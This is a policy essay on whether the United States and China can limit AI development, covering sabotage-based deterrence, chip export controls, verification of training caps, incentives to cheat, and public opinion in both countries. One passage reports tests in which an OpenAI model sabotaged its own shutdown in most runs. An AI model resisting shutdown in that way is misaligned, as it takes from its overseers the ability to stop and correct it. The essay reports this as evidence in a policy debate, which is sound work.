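Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage can restrain AI development even without a treaty. If one country's project might escape control or give that country lasting dominance, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before that happens. A government that expects this should hold back. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

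Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks of increasing severity. Spies start by reading a laboratory's internal messages. Hackers or insiders then secretly sabotage a training run so that the model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next. Missile strikes come last, though the researchers doubt anyone would need them. A government could bury its data centers to protect them, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still get in, or strike while the site was being built.

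This kind of deterrence appeals to hawks because it depends on American strength instead of Chinese honesty. It could also lead to an agreement. A government that feared sabotage would have a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a data center was running only consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues have no faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They think a treaty without verification would be "toothless," and that countries would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

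But the same logic gives China a reason to sabotage American projects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two governments agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable by restricting missile defenses. Conservatives who admired Reagan's proposed missile shield disliked that vulnerability, and nationalists might ask why Chinese hackers should decide when an American laboratory has gone too far.

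The threat may not stay stable either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it depends on each country being able to see and disrupt the other's projects. The paper cites as precedents Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of those targets had an arsenal like China's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, countries could make the threat only with missiles, and any crisis would become far more dangerous.

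### Chips as leverage

Washington already uses a milder form of pressure. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib wrote in October that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it in second place forever. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they therefore want the United States to offer a mutual slowdown and be ready to throttle China's access to chips if Beijing refuses.

That would hurt China. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. McGuire handled AI policy toward China at Biden's National Security Council and worked on arms control with Russia in Trump's first administration.

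American policy on chip exports has changed direction twice in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began judging license applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which are just below the most advanced, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In November it tightened the rules again. Data centers using advanced American chips now need a license to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

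The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was adding pressure while he argued for dialogue. But the announcement describes the rule as closing a loophole and does not offer to relax it in return for anything.

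A threat helps a negotiator only if the other side believes he will carry it out and will stop if they comply. Beijing could doubt both after a loosening in January and a tightening in November.

Goldstein and Salib would give up the throttling in exchange for a slowdown, much as Nixon gave up most of his missile defense in 1972, but McGuire would keep the chip controls out of the talks. He wants Washington to close every loophole in them and widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects a China that far behind to welcome even modest limits on American AI, and to comply for fear of what the United States could do if it caught a violation. But a president with a two-year lead would still have to persuade other hawks at home to limit it.

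### A common enemy

Both governments have reason to fear that terrorists will use AI to make weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had little expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group with AI's help could do far more damage. They want the great powers to track advanced chips as they track uranium. McGuire, who expects little good faith from Beijing, agrees that the two countries share an interest in stopping such attacks and will eventually have to cooperate on it.

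An agreement aimed at terrorists would not slow research in either country. It could require governments to stop chip smuggling, protect models from theft, and keep companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Nobody can take weights back once others have downloaded them. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a ban on publishing dangerous ones might restrict China more than the United States, which hawks would like.

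It would do nothing about attacks by governments. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four intrusions succeeded. Hawks can reasonably worry more about this enemy than about a cult.

### Why some hawks would sign nothing

The most complete hawkish argument against limits came from the National Institute for Public Policy in July, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Michaela Dodge, one of the institute's scholars, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, cite the Anthropic case among others and believe Beijing wants AI agreements because it "intends to cheat."

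Their main point is that a treaty would bind only the United States if American courts enforced it against American companies while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it, as they say it could. They cite the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s and 1930s, which the other parties knew about and did nothing to stop. A cheater also keeps learning about the technology that the honest party has stopped developing.

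They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain the most from secretly speeding up while others slowed down. They also think diplomats make a "category error" when they treat AI as something to count and cap. In a single day one model could do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins, and an inspector would see no change. Cooperation might even spread the technology. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program shared nuclear knowledge for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programs.

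Instead of a treaty, they would deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent, while American companies develop AI as fast as possible.

McGuire also cites the two governments' 2024 dialogue on AI, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. Prominent strategists in China's armed forces call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers defend the lead they already have. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow got nothing substantive from nuclear talks until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They signed their hotline agreement and a partial test ban nine months later. China has had no such scare, and he concludes that it is unlikely to honor a meaningful limit now. He also doubted that the two countries would give up AI in any military area beyond nuclear weapons. The November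 pledge on human control, if Bessent described it accurately, is some evidence against that.

The proposal to deny China technology and race ahead has weaknesses of its own. Dodge and Hochberg report tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and they conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. But going faster does nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory. The controls they rely on can also be evaded. They mention three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organizations that sought to use such chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last five to ten years. A hawk who believes those estimates could conclude that the United States should bargain now, while it still has technology to withhold.

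### What inspectors could check

Supporters of limits mostly answer the cheating objection with verification. Reagan thought the Soviets cheated and signed a treaty anyway, under the motto "trust, but verify." AI is harder to inspect than missiles, though how much harder depends on what an agreement limits. Dodge and Hochberg are right that no inspector could follow everything a model is used for, but inspectors enforcing a cap on training would be looking for training runs, which are much bigger than individual uses of a model.

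The most detailed study, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is based on published research and 18 interviews. It considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that the country has no large undeclared projects.

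One way to check declared work needs no change to the chips themselves:

1. The developer tells inspectors which large jobs it ran, and keeps the code and data.
2. Inspectors rerun samples of those jobs on a small set of computers that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match.
3. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing the whole site did, and inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to that total.

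The last step is weak at data centers that combine old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, where *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that estimates are difficult. The paper is more optimistic about monitoring what enters and leaves a site. Guarded gates and cameras, like those the United States and the Soviet Union used at missile plants, could be ready in under two years and would show whether anyone had moved chips.

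Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, since the same chips do both. Negotiators faced a similar problem in 1987, when a banned Soviet missile closely resembled a legal one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes slowing the connections between chips. This would hinder training more than ordinary use, because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less communication between chips. Power use, heat and network traffic would give inspectors further clues from outside the building.

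Secret data centers are easier to find if they are huge. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot one, and Hausenloy would look for its enormous power consumption. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a government could hide a site or spread its chips among many smaller ones. American sales records help show how many chips China has, but they don't include chips that are smuggled in or made in Chinese factories. Tighter chip controls encourage both smuggling and Chinese production, which makes the search harder.

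| | Missiles under the 1987 treaty | A cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Any banned missile, wherever it turns up | Legal chips doing a forbidden job |
| What inspectors might learn | Details of missile designs | Code and models that a spy could copy |
| What a small violation is worth | A few missiles among thousands of warheads | Possibly one system that changes the balance |
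| Whether the methods existed | Yes, mostly guards, cameras and satellites | Partly, since some key devices exist only as designs |

Small measurement errors matter more with chips than with missiles. If a company had a million chips and inspectors could measure their total work to within 5 percent, the company could hide the work of 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define a large project as one that uses thousands of chips, far fewer than could be hidden. They suggest that a practical agreement might set its threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips. Such an agreement could catch the largest training runs, but they concede that a dangerous system might not need to run on many chips.

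### Making cheating a bad bet

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little preparation, but the first three need years of work, and a determined government could probably get around them today.

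Several weak checks can together make detection likely. If each of the last three had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 66 percent. If all six worked that well, it would be 88 percent. But a cheater would choose whichever kind of violation was hardest to detect, and the checks that depend on people would work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison for doing the same. This partly supports Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that a treaty would bind the more open country more tightly.

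How good the checks must be depends on what happens to a government that gets caught. In a simple model, a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if someone exposes it. Cheating stops paying when the chance of exposure is higher than

G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than 50 percent chance of catching a cheater. If the loss is three times the gain, 25 percent is enough. If nobody will punish a cheater, the loss is zero and even perfect inspection fails to deter cheating, which is roughly what happened with Versailles.

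The deterrence arguments therefore help answer the cheating objection. A credible threat to cut off chips or sabotage a forbidden project raises L, which makes up for violations that inspectors miss. But the model holds only if violations are exposed in time. If a training run takes four months and inspectors need five to prove a violation, the cheater will already have the system. A deal should therefore specify which suspicious findings, such as a refused inspection, would trigger a response before there is proof.

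The gain from cheating also depends on the agreement. Erica Lonergan noted in November that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares them to the voluntary steps Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to avoid accidental war. The United States would lose a warning if China failed to report an incident, but it could lose its lead if China secretly broke a cap on training.

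### What voters think of China's word

In May 2024 the pollster McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports that 74 percent had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. The share was 89 percent among baby boomers and older voters and 30 percent among Generation Z.

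The pollsters asked about the Communist Party by name and did not mention inspections. Respondents could choose a great deal of trust, some trust or none, so people with a little trust had no obvious answer. The poll is also two and a half years old. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 76 percent of Republicans thought the Party controlled both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helped one could help the other. That question was about trade, but the result gives no sign that distrust has faded.

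Most Republicans in the 2024 poll did not want an AI race, despite distrust of Beijing. At first, 66 percent preferred limits on AI development and 19 percent wanted it to go as quickly as possible. After the pollsters told them that slowing down could let China take the lead and asked whether they trusted Beijing, 50 percent still preferred limits and 35 percent wanted speed. At least 32 percent of Republicans both distrusted Beijing completely and wanted limits. The question was about American development, though, so some may have wanted American rules without any treaty.

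The University of Maryland's 2025 survey came closer to testing the objection. Before people were asked about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, they read that limits on the United States and its allies could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons anyway. According to CISSM, 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against the ban convincing, while 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing. Seventy-four percent then supported the treaty, which included an international agency to enforce it, so many of these supporters must have taken the objection seriously. They may worry less about an enemy's secret drones, though, than they would about a secret superintelligence.

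The May 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation shows how much support a deal with China might have if voters did not have to worry about cheating. Eighty-three percent of its Republican respondents were concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals would exploit advanced AI. Seventy-seven percent supported a deal to keep AI from terrorists, 47 percent strongly. The question described a deal that Trump would force on China, so respondents did not have to consider whether China would cheat. Most Republicans probably like the idea of such a deal but doubt that Beijing would keep it.

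Republicans also support the kind of pressure that might make Beijing keep its word. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,023 likely voters in which between 68 and 77 percent of Republicans supported each of three bills to tighten control over advanced chips or the equipment that makes them. No concession to hawks would be easier to explain to voters, but China's diplomats used the 2024 talks on AI safety to complain about such controls.

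## How a hawk's offer is received abroad, and what Chinese nationalists accept

An agreement on AI needs support in China as well as in the United States, and some of what helps in one country hurts in the other. A hawk's record of hostility to countries like China makes American voters more likely to believe him when he makes peace, but it gives people in those countries less reason to believe him.

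### Why foreigners doubt a hawk

Mattes and Weeks, whose earlier experiment measured the hawk's advantage at home, studied how people respond to a foreign hawk's offer in a 2022 article. In the spring of 2021 they ran two survey experiments on American adults, using a scenario set in 2027 in which the United States and Russia were competing in the Arctic. A fictional Russian leader made a friendly speech and closed some of his Arctic bases. The researchers randomly described him as favoring either military or diplomatic solutions. Respondents then said whether the American president should close bases too. The United States was the stronger power in the Arctic in one experiment (2,186 people), and Russia was in the other (2,389 people).

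| Stronger power in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Would close American bases | Extra support if the Russian was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points, possibly chance |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger, about 30 percent of respondents would return a hawk's small concession and about 46 percent a dove's. When Russia was stronger, only about 17 percent would return the hawk's, and the dove's lead was not statistically significant. Mattes and Weeks had expected a large concession to narrow the dove's lead, since closing most of a country's bases is hard to fake. The large concession raised support for returning the gesture, but it did not narrow the dove's lead by a statistically significant amount.

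Respondents in both experiments were 31 points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. But that belief mattered much less when their own country was behind. Seeing the Russian leader as sincere raised support for closing bases by 16 points when the United States was stronger and by only 5 when Russia was.

The result for the weaker country is more worrying for an AI agreement. If people in China see their country as behind in AI, they are in the same position as the Americans in the experiment who faced a stronger Russia, and they might respond coolly to a small American gesture, whoever made it. Support for reciprocating rose a lot only when the concession reversed the balance of power, and no American hawk would offer that on AI. Mattes and Weeks suggest that strong countries may find it hard to persuade rivals to make peace.

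Mattes and Weeks surveyed only Americans. They expect people elsewhere, including in non-democracies, to be just as skeptical of hawks, but they did not test this. The Russian leader in their study also acted first and asked for nothing binding in return. An agreement with inspections would depend less on anyone's sincerity.

They think the best pairing may be a hawk in the country where peace is hardest to sell and a dove in the country where it is easiest. Ronald Reagan faced strong opposition at home to a deal with Moscow, while Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a country in economic decline, faced less. The opening to China in 1972 fits the idea poorly, because Mao Zedong was not a dove. But Mao and Richard Nixon shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, so neither needed to think the other was peace-loving. Few American hawks would call Xi Jinping a dove, so a deal between him and Donald Trump would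 probably have to rest on shared interests or on verification.

### What lets a Chinese leader back down

Chinese leaders have to deal with nationalists even though they don't face elections. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss concluded from five surveys taken between 1998 and 2016 that Chinese attitudes are "generally hawkish," as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Growing Hawkishness*. Majorities wanted China to rely more on military strength and approved of sending troops to retake disputed islands. The dissertation *Harnessing the Masses* reports that popular nationalism reduced imports and investment from Japan during the 2012 dispute over the islands that China calls the Diaoyu. It also warns against exaggerating the government's influence over opinion and notes that support for hawkish policies can fade.

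*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) reports a 2015 survey experiment on how a Chinese leader could make a concession without angering the public. Respondents read about a leader who held back from using force in a hypothetical conflict with Japan, with one of five justifications or circumstances. Four made backing down more acceptable: threatening economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, pointing to the damage war would do to China's development, and accepting United Nations mediation. The fifth, an American military threat, did not raise approval and may have made people more hostile.

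Applied to AI, these justifications work unevenly:

- The appeal to a peaceful identity transfers easily. Xi already calls for keeping AI under human control.
- The cost to development is a good reason to set up a hotline, which might prevent a war. It is a poor reason to cap AI training, because Beijing presents AI as a source of development, and the cap would be the cost.
- A role for the United Nations would help in China, but it is the one feature American nationalists are most certain to reject.
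- Pledging another form of pressure could mean that Beijing accepts a limit while promising to build its own chips. American hawks would dislike that too.

Chinese leaders can talk tough and still have room to compromise. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) describes two experiments in China on territorial disputes, one hypothetical and one that reminded people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. Surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 also found that leaders lost support when they made empty threats. So Beijing can criticize American AI policy in general terms and still sign an agreement, as long as it hasn't threatened a specific consequence and then failed to impose it.

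Specific grievances are riskier. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. If Chinese officials call American chip controls an insult to the nation, they will find it harder to accept limits on AI while the controls remain.

Weiss and Dafoe also found two messages that made restraint more popular. One linked holding back now to success later, and the other recalled past injustice by foreigners. Both would be awkward to use in support of an AI agreement. "We accept limits today and will prevail tomorrow" might satisfy a nationalist in Beijing, but a hawk in Washington would read it as an admission that China meant to cheat.

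People in China may accept a concession if they get something in return. In a March 2026 poll reported in China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), respondents considered hypothetical Philippine proposals under which China would back down on claims in the South China Sea. More people supported negotiating than opposed it if Manila reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The nearest equivalent in AI would be looser American chip controls.

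### What people in China think of AI

The best recent comparison is a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China, which the polling firm Ipsos conducted between late January and early March 2026. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked respondents to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

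| Average answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI are appropriate (six uses) | 5.39 | 4.88 |
| A defense system that destroys enemy units on its own is appropriate | 4.98 | 4.31 |
| Machines should never decide life and death without human control | 5.49 | 6.05 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.59 |
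| I trust the other country to behave responsibly | 3.22 | 2.90 |

Of the nine publics surveyed, the Chinese were the most supportive of military AI overall, the most hawkish, the most convinced of AI's benefits and the least worried about its risks. An argument based on the danger of losing control therefore has less existing concern to appeal to in China than in the United States. Still, most Chinese answers leaned toward keeping human control, so a pledge that people will make the important military decisions should not be hard to defend there. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to defend, because respondents were fairly comfortable with an autonomous system that defends China.

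Across the nine countries, respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. If that is right, frightening the Chinese public about AI could increase support for an arms race.

Chinese respondents also had the most confidence in international rules and cooperation. That seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that their Chinese participants preferred national to international rules for AI. But people can easily approve of international order in general and still want their own government to regulate their own industry.

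These averages may be misleading. The online panel left out people who don't use the internet, and Jungherr and colleagues warn that the averages are only roughly comparable between countries. Their measures of attitudes to AI also included whether it would help parties communicate with voters or manipulate them, which means little in a one-party state. The larger problem is that respondents in China cannot be sure who will see their answers, so we can't tell how sincere they were in rating their own country 6.17 out of 7 for responsible behavior.

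Respondents' caution about criticizing the government distorts experiments less than ordinary polls. If caution raises everyone's stated approval by the same amount, the difference between two groups who read different texts stays the same. Caution could still hide an effect by pushing both groups close to the top of the scale.

### The objection to second place

Beijing tells its own people that China must do well in AI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and contrasts this with the American plan to win a race, which implies a finish line. China's "AI+" policy describes the technology as "a powerful engine of economic development," and Chinese developers care less than American ones about building a machine that matches people at everything. China has also gone further than the United States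 in passing laws on AI, including rules for public chatbots. Chinese companies would therefore be used to compulsory checks at home, but not to a limit that foreigners helped set.

Beijing stresses equality when it talks about cooperation. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and objected to technology monopolies and to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Most people in China seem receptive to this message, since the vast majority say in polls that the United States seeks to limit China's development.

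Beijing has objected before to arms control that would preserve other countries' lead. In 1963 it denounced the partial nuclear test ban as a fraud that protected the monopoly of countries with the bomb, and it tested its own bomb the next year. It signed the full test ban in 1996, two months after its last test, but has never ratified it. Judging by this record, China is more willing to accept a limit once it would no longer be left behind. An American hawk could answer that China waits to accept limits until it has what it wants.

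Whether a cap on training keeps China in second place depends on how negotiators write it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 40. If both countries freeze at their current levels, or both cut by half, China stays at 40 percent of the American level for as long as the agreement lasts. American hawks would like that, and Chinese nationalists would call it a trap. If both accept a ceiling of 100, China may catch up while the United States stands still, so the reactions reverse. If the ceiling is 300, the United States reaches it first, but China is not locked into second place. That version would be the easiest to win support for in both countries, but it would not slow either of them for some time.

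If chip controls kept China from buying or making enough chips to reach 300, even an equal ceiling would be unequal in practice, and Beijing would point this out.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said that the United States and China must pace AI development. But Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, found that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing AI before they met in September, and perhaps even hostile to the idea. The columnist John Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, guessed that Xi might answer an American request by telling Trump that if he was worried about his own AI getting out of control, he should do something about it. That reply would be popular in China, since the best-known AI accidents this year involved American systems.

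### When each public hears what the other is told

Chinese news outlets report what American politicians tell their voters, and American outlets report what Chinese leaders tell their public. An American president therefore cannot make an argument to voters at home without it reaching Beijing.

The case from national leadership carries the greatest risk. Most Republicans like the idea of Trump forcing China to accept American rules, but if a president talked that way, a Chinese leader who then signed an agreement would appear to have obeyed. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Quek and Koo found that Beijing can make de-escalation more acceptable by presenting it as a win, but that American leaders can undercut this by using the same language. Beijing's claim of victory may likewise undercut the American one.

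Milder talk of a race causes a similar problem. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that it makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes small steps: exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises on accidents, shared terms, and a way to communicate when nobody knows whether a failure was an attack. Washington and Beijing have started on some of these. Xiao does not propose caps, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese experts think they can defend now than of what they might accept later.

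Arguments from leverage are harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. The experiment by Quek and Johnston suggests that open military threats backfire, which counts against boasting that the United States could sabotage Chinese data centers. But *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports two experiments in China, with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023, in which reading about the West's military response to Russia's invasion lowered support for invading Taiwan. Reading about the West's economic measures made little difference, and reading about Russia's invasion slightly raised support for using force, including against Taiwan.

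The two results are compatible. Evidence that a war would go badly can make people cautious, while a threat aimed at their own country in the middle of a crisis can make them angry. A president who wants to use leverage would therefore do better to show it than to announce it, but American hawks need to hear about it before they will support a deal. Chip controls are public and aimed at China, but they are not a military threat, and no experiment described here tested how people in China respond to them. Beijing gave no reason for leaving the pledge on military AI out of its account of the Shenzhen meeting, but it may have done so because new chip rules took effect that day and a concession would have been hard to explain.

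The arguments that work best abroad are about dangers to both countries, such as terrorists, accidents, or a war started by a machine failure. Neither public has to admit defeat to accept them. They are also easiest to use in support of the mildest agreements. The sovereignty argument works better abroad than one might expect, because Beijing also dislikes foreign interference. But if both governments refuse foreign inspectors, they can be left with no way to verify an agreement.

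Chinese messages cause the same trouble abroad. When Beijing publicizes its citizens' anger to show that it will not back down, it tends to provoke people in other countries more than it deters them, according to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports that foreign-policy experts in the region reacted similarly. After reading about official threats, online outrage and street protests in China, they thought Beijing was more likely to use force and became more supportive of tough countermeasures. An American hawk who saw Chinese crowds denouncing an AI cap would probably conclude that Beijing would break it.

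Explaining each side to the other does not reliably help. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, also summarized by HKU, found that asking people to take the other country's perspective can backfire when they feel their country's identity or goals are under threat.

Beijing has more control than Washington over what its public hears, but that control has limits. *Twisted Tongue* reports an experiment run in December 2022, when China abruptly dropped its strict COVID policy. It argues that propaganda becomes less persuasive when it contradicts what officials said before. Beijing has spent years describing American limits on Chinese technology as containment, so it would struggle to present a limit agreed with Washington as wise. It would find this easier if it could claim the limit as its own proposal.

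Governments sometimes solve the problem by letting each side describe the deal in its own words. In the communiqué that ended Nixon's 1972 visit to China, the two governments set out their positions on Taiwan separately. The separate texts of September 2026 used two names for AI, which did no harm because a hotline works the same under either name. A cap on training, however, needs a single number and a single definition of what counts, and both publics could read them.
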